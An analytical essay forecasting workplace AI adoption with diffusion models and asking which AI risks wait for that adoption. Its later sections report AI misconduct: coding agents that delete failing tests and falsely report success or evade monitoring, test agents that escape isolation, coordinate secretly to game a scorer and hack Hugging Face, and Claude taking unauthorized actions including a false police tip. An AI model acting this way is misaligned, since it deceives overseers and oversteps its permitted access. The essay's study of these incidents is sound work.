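If this model were fitted to data on AI, q could not be read as the strength of social learning, because anything else that speeds up adoption as the number of users grows, including falling prices and better products, also raises q. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) makes this point about home solar panels. Its estimate of p was indistinguishable from zero, which reduces the Bass model to a logistic curve with r equal to q. Taken literally, that would mean no household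 installed panels because of an advertisement or a subsidy, which is hard to believe.

### Half of American firms by the end of 2028?

In the Census series that Kent Applied publishes, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent in 0.88 years, between the surveys of 3 to 16 November 2025 and 21 September to 4 October 2026.

With a ceiling of 100 percent, the ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.209 to 0.326. Its logarithm rose from −1.564 to −1.120, an increase of 0.444 in 0.88 years, so r is 0.444/0.88, or about 0.50 a year. Half of firms use AI when the logarithm reaches zero, which happens 1.120/0.50, or about 2.2, years after the later measurement. Ninety percent use it about 6.6 years after that same measurement.

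Responses to the Bureau's older, narrower question show a similar growth rate. Tabarrok reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, which also implies an r of about 0.5. Allen found that the share grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, which implies an r of about 0.56.

The growth rate is therefore fairly consistent, but the forecast depends just as much on the ceiling and on why firms adopt. Each curve in the next table passes through 17.3 and 24.6 percent.

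| Curve | Years from October 2026 until half of firms use AI | Until 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 3.2 | Never |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | Never | Never |
| Bass, ceiling 100%, p = 0.03 and q = 0.36 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Bass, ceiling 100%, outside influence only (p = 0.105) | 3.9 | 19 |

In late April 2026, halfway between the two surveys, the five curves put the share of firms using AI between 20.7 and 21.0 percent. The survey is far too noisy to detect a difference of 0.3 points, since its result fell by 1.4 points in two weeks that winter. A year of data can therefore hardly distinguish a future in which almost every firm uses AI from one in which most never do, and it cannot rule out that firms have no influence on each other.

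Waiting a little longer would not help much in telling a ceiling of 100 percent from one of 60 percent. The logistic curves with those ceilings predict 29.6 and 29.1 percent for April 2027. The gap grows to 1.4 points by October 2027 and reaches 5 points in October 2028.

The surveyed share of firms using AI was about 19.7 percent in late April 2026, below all five curves, so adoption must have been slower before then and faster afterwards. Averaging six surveys at a time gives 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent for the four successive twelve-week periods, which means the growth rate rose from 0.30 to 0.51 and then to 0.64. Half of firms would be using AI by August 2030 if growth fell back to the lowest of these rates, or by July 2028 if it stayed at the highest.

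This acceleration is evidence against both the 40 percent ceiling and the curve that assumes only outside influence, since both imply that growth is already slowing. But it does not show that firms are copying each other, because better models or more enthusiastic managers could have had the same effect.

The forecast also depends heavily on how use is defined. The Ramp index, reported by the St. Louis Fed, shows that more than half of businesses were already paying for AI in September 2026, two years ahead of the Census projection. Among firms with 250 or more staff, the average Willison calculated rose from 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. At that rate, it would reach 50 percent in spring 2027.

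### Why fitted curves go wrong

S-shaped curves usually fit the past well, which makes them seem more reliable than they are. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. Growth may not slow until adoption reaches half its ceiling. In that case, even perfect early data could not distinguish a ceiling of 50 percent from one of 100 percent.

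Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it progressed. Before the epidemic reached its turning point, each new fit tended to place that point close to the date of the forecast. Predictions of "peak oil" went wrong in a similar way, as successive forecasters announced that world production was about to decline.

Early adopters may also differ from other firms. If the first 25% of firms to use AI are mostly software companies and consultancies, their behaviour may be a poor guide to when a roofing company will start.

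Models fitted to early data also tend to underestimate the eventual number of adopters. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien examined twelve innovations and found that the estimated ceiling kept rising as they added later data. In simulations, the Bass model could underestimate the ceiling by 20 percent and overestimate q by 30 percent. Anyone who fits it to early data on AI may therefore underestimate how many people will adopt AI and overestimate how much their colleagues influence them. More flexible models did not solve the problem and generally gave less stable estimates.

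A section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, but notes that some researchers distrust any ceiling estimated before the midpoint. Their distrust seems justified for AI, because nobody knows whether firms have reached the midpoint. Choosing the highest ceiling corrects a known bias but does not resolve that uncertainty.

More detailed models can forecast adoption more accurately when the data exist. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to early adoption missed the number of new adopters in later quarters by an average of 47 percent, while a model of individual decisions to buy now or wait missed by 16 percent. A comparable model for AI would need records of what each firm or worker could gain from using it and when each one started.

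### A product that keeps improving

A constant ceiling makes little sense if the technology keeps becoming useful for more kinds of work. A firm that had no use for a chatbot in 2024 may have a use for an agent in 2027. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve therefore sets the ceiling too low. It instead adds three overlapping curves: one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for more autonomous systems. This is more realistic, but it triples the number of parameters to estimate, and nobody has data on the last curve yet.

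Hybrid corn, like AI, improved as it spread. When researchers planted 41 of one company's hybrids, released between 1934 and 1989, side by side, the newer ones yielded more, by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each year of release. Farmers who adopted in 1940 were buying better seed than those who adopted in 1934, so the growth rates for corn adoption already include the effect of a better product. But AI has been improving much faster. If a new model can do a task its predecessor could not, use may jump in a way that no smooth curve predicts.

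Adoption can also fall, which neither the logistic nor the Bass model allows. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) links the spread of technology through networks to cycles of boom and bust. It also notes that few quantitative models of AI's spread exist. One of the studies it cites found AI spreading through an American higher education institution 2.34 times as fast as classic benchmarks.

### The technologies nobody plots

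Hybrid corn and diesel locomotives are well known partly because they were widely adopted. Historians have less reason to plot the spread of something that stalled at 4 percent, and companies rarely keep years of sales figures for products they have withdrawn. Averages such as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 therefore come mostly from successes, and forecasts based on them may overestimate the final level of adoption.

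Useful practices often fail to spread, as happened with boiling water in Los Molinas, pit planting in Malawi and the new die in Sialkot. AI has already spread further than any of these, with around half of American employees using it at work at least occasionally, and it is unlikely to vanish like a failed product. But survivorship bias is still a reason to doubt that AI must come to do most of the work in the offices that have it, the way diesels came to pull every train.

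This bias works in the opposite direction from the tendency of fitted curves to level off too low, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### How good have AI forecasts been?

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The predictions came from AI researchers, the public, company leaders and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

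Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

Some forecasts have been accurate, however. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI scored 82.

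Todd's scoring covers capability and revenue much more than depth of use, but it does include a forecast of the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help. Most forecasters expected 4 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. They were again too low, but by far less than on mathematics. Most also expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Past underestimates of what AI can do are therefore a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast of workplace use, but not to assume that use will surge whenever test scores do.

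Firms have predicted their own adoption reasonably well a few months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use matched this at the end of June. In the survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms' answers the following winter implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and actual use averaged 21.1 percent from May to July 2026. These plans are probably a better guide to the next six months than any fitted curve, but they don't help forecast adoption in 2030.

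### From firms that use AI to work that nobody checks

A better forecast for oversight multiplies four shares:

unchecked AI work = share of firms using AI × share of their workers who use it × share of those workers' tasks done with AI × share of those tasks done without human review

Suppose thirty of the forty claims handlers each use an assistant for one task in five, and one in ten of the results goes out unread. AI then does 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.5 percent, of the office's work unchecked. If the office completes 2,000 tasks a week, that is thirty tasks. An estimate for the whole economy has to weight each firm by its number of staff.

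Nobody seems to have measured all four shares in the same workplaces, so the starting values below are rough estimates for the United States in late 2026. If firms employing 60 percent of workers use AI, and 75 percent of their staff do, then 45 percent of all workers use it, in line with the May 2026 survey. The 60 percent estimate is between two survey results. Firms employing 41 percent of workers told the Census Bureau that their staff used AI, and 69 percent of executives in Yotzov and colleagues said their firm used it. If the 45 percent who use AI do so for a fifth of their tasks, it helps with 9 percent of all tasks. That is between the 5.7 percent Todd gives for the end of 2025 and his forecast of 12 percent by 2027.

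Any estimate of the share of AI work that nobody reviews is a guess. The nearest evidence concerns programmers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because the extra code was held up waiting for human review. So people were still checking much of the work, and the delay gives employers a reason to check less.

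The three cases for late 2029 rest on these assumptions:

- **Slow:** AI levels off at firms employing 70 percent of workers. Most staff still use it for letters, summaries and searches, and employers keep checking as much as they do now.
- **Middle:** AI spreads between firms at roughly the recent rate. The average user has found twice as many tasks for it, and employers let agents handle some routine work alone.
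- **Fast:** Managers build AI into most office processes, agents do much of the setting up, and employers check only half of the results.

| | Late 2026 | Slow, 2029 | Middle, 2029 | Fast, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, weighted by staff | 60% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Workers in those firms who use it | 75% | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Those workers' tasks done with AI | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
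| Those tasks done without review | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| **All work that AI does unchecked** | **0.9%** | **1.4%** | **5.8%** | **27%** |

In the middle case, unchecked work grows more than sixfold even though none of the four shares more than doubles. Hybrid corn spread in a similar way in Iowa. In 1933, a tenth of the farmers in Ryan and Gross's two communities had adopted it, but it covered only 0.7 percent of the state's corn land. Ten years later it covered 99.5 percent, because more farmers had adopted it and each had planted more of it.

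The fast result is about nineteen times the slow one. Most of that gap comes from the share without review, which contributes a factor of 5, and the share of tasks, which contributes a factor of 2.4. The share of firms contributes a factor of only 1.4, and the share of workers 1.2. Surveys track the share of firms most closely, although it makes little difference to this forecast, and they do not track the share without review.

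Multiplying the four estimates also compounds their errors. If each is a fifth too high, the product is about twice what it should be. The shares are probably correlated too, because when an agent can finish a task alone, people can more easily hand over more tasks and stop reading the results. The extreme cases are therefore more plausible than if the shares varied independently.

Social learning mainly affects the share of workers who use AI and the share of their tasks they use it for. Managers' orders, software updates and people's own experiments also affect both. Social learning has less influence on whether a firm adopts AI, although managers do watch their rivals. Whether anyone reviews the results depends mostly on employers' rules, the law and how often the AI fails. Colleagues can also increase or reduce review. Hearing about a clause that an AI invented makes people check more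 carefully, while seeing a colleague stop checking makes it seem safe to stop.

The middle case gives a rough estimate of how long slow learning could delay the growth of unchecked work. Suppose workers learn from each other so slowly that by late 2029 only 70 percent of staff in the firms with AI use it, for 30 percent of their tasks. Unchecked work would then be 3.6 percent of the total instead of 5.8 percent, and at the middle case's growth rate it would reach 5.8 percent about nine months later. Employers could cancel this delay by letting a third of AI's results go unread instead of a fifth.

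## Which risks from AI wait for workplace adoption?

Slow learning between colleagues can delay harms from ordinary workers using AI, such as wrongly refused insurance claims, but not accidents during an AI company's own tests. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened at AI companies.

### How many adopters a harm needs

Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan disagreed in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, partly because they had different adopters in mind. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said Narayanan was asking when AI will have taken over the last job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms. Cotra was asking where the first serious harm will occur. Regulation and people's preferences hold back helpful uses, but Cotra expects them to hold back harmful ones much less.

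In early October 2026, 24.6 percent of American firms used AI, and the forecast's logistic curve had a growth rate of about 0.5 a year. Suppose slower learning between people halved that rate from then on. A harm that becomes serious once half of firms use AI would arrive after 4.5 years instead of 2.2. One that requires three quarters of firms would arrive after 8.9 years instead of 4.4. A harm that requires only one firm in a hundred would not be delayed, because adoption passed that level years ago.

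| Harm | Who has to use AI | Does slow learning between colleagues delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors repeated across many offices | Many workplaces | Yes, but it delays warnings too |
| Job loss | Many workplaces | Partly, since managers can cut jobs without it |
| Dependence on AI decisions | Many workplaces | At first, until competition takes over |
| Cyberattacks and fraud | A few people | No, and it can hold back defenders |
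| Unintended actions by AI during tests or internal use | The developer | No |
| AI research that produces much more capable AI | The developer | Only if the research needs data from ordinary work |

### Errors, jobs and dependence

The claim that slow adoption leaves more time to deal with AI's risks is most convincing for everyday errors. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring about as often. One agent, assigned to convert a set of software tests to a new format, deleted a test it could not get to work, then reported the conversion as complete.

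The sessions came from a public collection and from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But if it held generally, 50 sessions a day would produce about one misleading report, and 50,000 would produce about a thousand.

However, the error rate may not stay constant as use grows. Claims handlers who have to discover every fault themselves will probably make more mistakes per letter than handlers whose colleagues warn them. When workers are slow to learn from each other, therefore, fewer of them use AI, but each user may do more harm.

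Effects on employment also seem to depend on wide adoption. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who shares their view that AI will change the labour market slowly. Thompson notes that American unemployment is below 5 percent and that employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

The obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan stress, such as reorganising work and satisfying regulators, have little to do with whether colleagues teach each other. An insurer that passes its claims to AI agents could dismiss half its handlers even if none of them had learned anything from a colleague. Slow social learning protects jobs mainly where an employer relies on its existing staff to work out what AI can do.

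Companies may also come to depend on AI for their decisions. Cotra described a future in which people hold the title of chief executive but have to let AI make the decisions because every rival does. Narayanan agreed that companies were moving toward this but expected it to take decades, and he was not sure it would be a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which no company could now sensibly do without.

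The comparison with the internet is only partly reassuring. A company that depends on the internet can still set its own prices, but a manager who cannot compete without AI's advice will find it hard to overrule that advice. Slow learning could delay this dependence while managers are still finding out whether the advice is good. Once rivals are winning customers with it, though, a manager may follow it without being convinced that it is good.

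### Attackers do not need colleagues

Kapoor and Narayanan clarify in their reply to Thompson that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy. They do not use it to dismiss the risk of misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt the technology. That risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

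Thompson thinks some AI systems may be dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits would gain little time, since publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best. They would prefer paying people to report security flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and these programs have become important tools for defenders. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful. In the early days of internet attacks, for example, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

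Their proposal implies that slow learning between colleagues can increase a risk rather than delay it, because defence needs many more adopters than attack does. Suppose criminals immediately start using a new AI tool to find flaws in hospital computers. A hundred hospitals could use AI to find and repair the same flaws, but their technicians learn how from one another. If five hospitals start each month, the average hospital remains exposed for about ten months, compared with about five months if ten start each month.

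Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who gets advice on biological weapons from AI still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These obstacles delay attacks, but the delay does not depend on how quickly workplaces adopt AI.

Cotra asked what should happen if a trial showed that AI could guide high school students through making a deadly virus. Narayanan preferred controls on materials but accepted that compelling evidence could justify some kind of pause in AI development, provided the pause kept attackers from getting this ability. It could not do that if freely available models were already as good.

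### The incidents of July and October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

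This did not depend on adoption by ordinary workplaces. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

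The agents also learned from one another much faster than people do. More than 50 were posting within hours of the first message, and within three days about 700 were taking part in the attack. By comparison, hybrid corn took five years to reach a tenth of the farmers in the two communities Ryan and Gross studied. Any delay caused by slow learning between people does not apply to AI agents that can write to each other.

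The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were much less serious. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a form it should not have, worked around restrictions on data and ran commands on a server with a security flaw. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

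One case is known in detail because the police discussed it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later.

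Other testers have seen similar behaviour. Models made 19 attempts to hack outside parties during safety testing in Britain, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

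People disagree about what went wrong in July. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the attack. Khlaaf thinks talk of machines with their own intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

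The disagreement affects what OpenAI should fix, but in either case the cause was inside the company, so slower adoption by insurers or hospitals would not have helped.

### What counts as deployment?

The July attack seems to contradict a central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The agents attacked a real company while they were still being tested.

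Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, whatever OpenAI called it. This is a reasonable use of the word, and the claim still holds under it. But deployment can then begin before any customer has the product, so the claim no longer supports the idea that slow uptake at work leaves time to prepare.

AI developers are also the fastest adopters of their own products. Their staff can use a model before anyone else can buy it, and they understand it well enough that they don't need to see other people use it first. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has written about 90 percent of its own code. A developer can therefore have used AI extensively for years while most firms are still trying it out on simple tasks like writing letters.

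Any delay at this stage has to come from the developers or from governments. After the incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI paused some of its work on models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses were voluntary. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not have covered what OpenAI's agents did in July.

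### Can AI become very capable without outside work?

Cotra worries more that AI companies will focus their systems on AI research first. They would sell just enough products to keep investors interested and wouldn't bother to perfect, say, a personal assistant, because a later model could build one more easily. The rest of the world would see little change for a few years and then face systems far more capable than anything it had used.

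Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. An agent that books flights, for example, has to learn by dealing with real airlines and making real mistakes, and customers will be slow to use it while those mistakes are expensive.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, develops this view into a fuller argument. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed reasons as follows:

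1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
2. Code suits them because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, AI companies have only descriptions of the work. Claude can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion, for example, but it isn't great at playing it.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because nobody knows how customers or voters will react until they do. An AI system that improves itself in isolation would get better at tests without getting equally better at the work.
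5. Companies must therefore put AI into real workplaces, slowly and expensively, to make it broadly capable.

As evidence that tests mislead, Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the software used in a well-known coding test would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted.

If Reed is right, slow learning at work would also slow the improvement of AI itself, a much larger effect than delaying errors in offices. Developers could not get far ahead of everyone else. On policy, Reed concludes that the growing concern about AI companies' internal use of AI may be misplaced.

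That conclusion goes too far. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. Companies could also get the data without waiting for workers to learn from each other. They could pay a few large firms for detailed records or, as Reed suggests they might, take over whole lines of business themselves. More importantly, AI can practise programming and hacking, the skills that mattered in the July attack, inside a data centre, where a computer can check most of the results. So even if AI needs years of contact with real insurers before it can run one, it may become dangerous in other ways without that contact.

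Training and running large models is expensive, so slow adoption could still restrain AI companies by limiting their income. It has not obviously done so yet, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected.

Cotra suggested that outsiders could learn which side is right by seeing how AI companies use their own systems, including whether they let AI lead teams, approve purchases or move large sums of money. Narayanan said that a rapid increase in how much companies trust AI with such tasks would substantially change his views. He also supported measures to make this trust visible, which he considered much less restrictive for companies than a ban on freely available models.

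### Could slow uptake be harmful?

Slow uptake is worrying partly because unused capability can build up. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, so a firm that uses AI lightly could still have a great deal of capability available to it.

Suppose AI can do 10 percent of the insurance office's tasks today, the office uses it for all of them, and AI becomes able to do another 10 percent every year. If the office takes up only 2 percent more each year, after four years it uses AI for 18 percent of its tasks when it could use it for 50. A new chief executive who closed that gap in a year would hand over 32 percent of the work in that year. An office that had kept pace would never have handed over more than 10 percent in a year, and its staff would have had four years to learn how AI fails at the harder tasks.

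Adoption can jump suddenly, as it did for ChatGPT's "thinking" models once the software chose them automatically. Railways that started late with diesels converted faster than the pioneers, but even the quickest took three or four years. A late adopter of AI could also learn from other firms' mistakes, but an insurer, for example, would still need time to change who approves what, unless agents can do the reorganising. Sudden adoption is therefore more plausible for features that arrive in an update than for whole processes.

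Slow adoption may also leave society with too few small failures to prepare it for large ones. Narayanan compares the defences that people develop against weak AI systems to an immune system. People can strengthen these defences as the systems improve, but they have none if they first meet a problem in a very capable system. He was criticising safety measures that hold a danger back completely until they fail, but the same reasoning applies to slow adoption at work.

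Cotra also wants harms to appear first in smaller forms, but doubts that practice will be enough. Powerful AI systems might work together against human control, and then people couldn't rely on some of them to police the others. The July incident gives this doubt some support, since hundreds of agents cooperated in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent. But Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

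The rarer a fault is, the more people have to use AI before they notice it. If an agent misreports its success in 2 percent of tasks, there is a 95 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 150 tasks. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, it takes about 30,000 tasks to reach the same chance of seeing it. The insurance office in the earlier example, where AI helped with about 300 tasks a week, would probably see the common fault within days but might not see the rare one for almost two years.

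These figures assume that somebody checks every result. But a failure can happen without anyone learning from it, as when the false murder tip sat in a spam folder for weeks. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. Employers could do something similar. If ten insurance offices pooled their records, they would probably find the rare fault in about ten weeks, without any office using AI for more of its work. Pooling records would help less with faults that appear only when many firms rely on the same model at once, such as a mistake that leads every insurer to refuse the same kind of claim.

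## Does oversight spread through organisations faster than the tools?

Insurance offices can pool records of AI's mistakes only if each office keeps them, and the argument from slow learning assumes that employers will use the extra time for tasks like this. Employers can issue rules and switch on logs about as quickly as they can buy software, though many have been slow to do even that. Learning to catch AI's mistakes takes longer, and people often have to learn it from the same experienced colleagues who could teach them to use the tools.

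### What a manager can order

Oversight inside an organisation has six main parts. A manager can order some of each part, but people have to learn the rest.

| Part of oversight | What a manager can order | What people have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which tools are in use | A list of licences, a block on some websites | That they can safely admit to using something else |
| Written rules | A policy | How the policy applies to an awkward case |
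| Review of output | A signature on every refusal | Where the AI tends to go wrong |
| Records of what agents did | Automatic logs | Which entries deserve a second look |
| Reporting of incidents | A form, and someone to receive it | What counts as an incident |
| Staff able to judge the work | Hours of training | The work itself, often over years |

The head of claims could probably arrange everything in the middle column within a month. The right-hand column takes longer, and much of it passes from one colleague to another. A new handler who signs fifty refusals a day can follow the signature rule and still miss every wrong policy date until somebody like Maria explains what to look for.

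*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would be a named reviewer with the authority to step in, a rule about when to do so, and a record of what happens when the AI behaves abnormally.

Logs should spread most easily, because software writes them. A vendor can include a log, or an alert for unusually large payments, in the same update as an agent. These safeguards can then reach every customer as fast as the agent does, but someone still has to read the log and act on the alert.

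### How many employers have rules?

In 2025, 30 percent of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had guidelines or a formal policy on using AI, while 44 percent said it was introducing AI tools. Even if every employer with rules was also introducing AI, about a third of the employees at organisations introducing it knew of no rules. Because the survey asked employees, it is a better guide to whether workers know of rules than to whether rules exist.

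Employers report more rules. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) interviewed 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026, and only 17 percent of those using AI said they had no policy on it. But a policy could be as informal as a spoken instruction from the owner, and even among large businesses only 56 percent had a formal written one. About half of businesses knew of regulators' guidance, and 19 percent found it clear.

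Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 3,500 firms in early 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Among firms using AI, 84 percent reported at least some human input or checking, including 67 percent that reported a significant amount, while 2 percent reported none.

These figures probably make review look more thorough than it is. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, who may know the rules for checking better than what staff actually check. DSIT acknowledges that the survey cannot detect tools that staff use without permission. The survey also counts firms rather than pieces of work, so a firm that reads every contract but sends out AI-written emails unread would still report some checking. Only 7 percent of the firms using AI had agents, whose work is easier to leave unread.

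Security practices for AI are less common. The DSIT and Home Office *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31 percent of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 percent had practices for managing its security risks. Some were only considering AI and may not have needed such practices yet.

The same survey suggests that older safeguards have spread slowly. Britain's government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protection against hackers, in 2014. By late 2025, 5 percent of businesses held it, up from 3 percent a year earlier, though 24 percent had all five types of protection it covers. Most large businesses (76 percent) had a formal plan for responding to a cyber incident, but only 21 percent of businesses with fewer than ten staff did.

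Safeguards can also be lost, since oversight needs upkeep in a way that a software licence does not. The share of small businesses with a formal cyber security policy rose to 59 percent one year and fell to 52 percent the next, about where it had been before the rise. Part of the rise and fall may be sampling error.

### How much use goes unreported?

Estimates of hidden use vary widely. A Deloitte survey found that almost one in ten British workers have used an AI tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employers. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two thirds of office workers secretly use banned tools.

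The two lower figures are closer than they look, because one is a share of all workers and the other a share of AI users. If 45 percent of workers use AI, as in the American survey of May 2026, a third of AI users is 15 percent of all workers. The two figures also measure different things, since people can hide their use of a permitted tool. The highest figure is hard to reconcile with the others and should not be applied to all workers. Deloitte sells advice on AI and might gain from a high number, which makes its low figure more believable.

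Some people keep quiet about using AI because they fear for their jobs. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*, reports from the same Deloitte survey that many worry their managers will conclude AI can do the job without them. A manager's promise not to punish anyone for admitting to AI use does not remove that worry.

Employers can also be unaware of AI use that staff aren't hiding. This may have been the case for most AI users in the 2024 German survey, who had found their main tool without their employer. Adding such tools to an official list may not be enough to produce better-trained users. Arntz and colleagues found that people whose employer had introduced their main tool were about 8 percentage points more likely to have had job training in the past year, but there was no clear difference among colleagues in the same workplace. Employers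 that introduce AI seem to train their staff more, whichever tools those staff use.

### How well do people check AI's work?

Even experts miss many of AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

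Experience therefore helped a great deal, although the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those scans wrong. This is a problem for employers that hope to train reviewers quickly, because people usually gain such experience by doing the work themselves. New claims handlers will get less of it if AI drafts their letters from the first day.

A short course on an AI tool is a poor substitute for knowing the work. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 percent of those who also had brief training in using it. The training may have made them too confident.

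That result comes from one task and an old model. Today's models would make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers may look less carefully when mistakes are rare, so they won't necessarily catch a larger share of a better model's errors.

There is little direct evidence on whether checking skills pass between colleagues. *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 78 junior consultants who had taken part in the GPT-4 experiment. The juniors' ideas for dealing with managers' worries about the tool's risks often conflicted with expert advice. For example, they tended to suggest changing people's habits on a single project instead of changing the system. A workplace champion who is good at getting colleagues started with a tool may therefore be the wrong person to teach them what to distrust.

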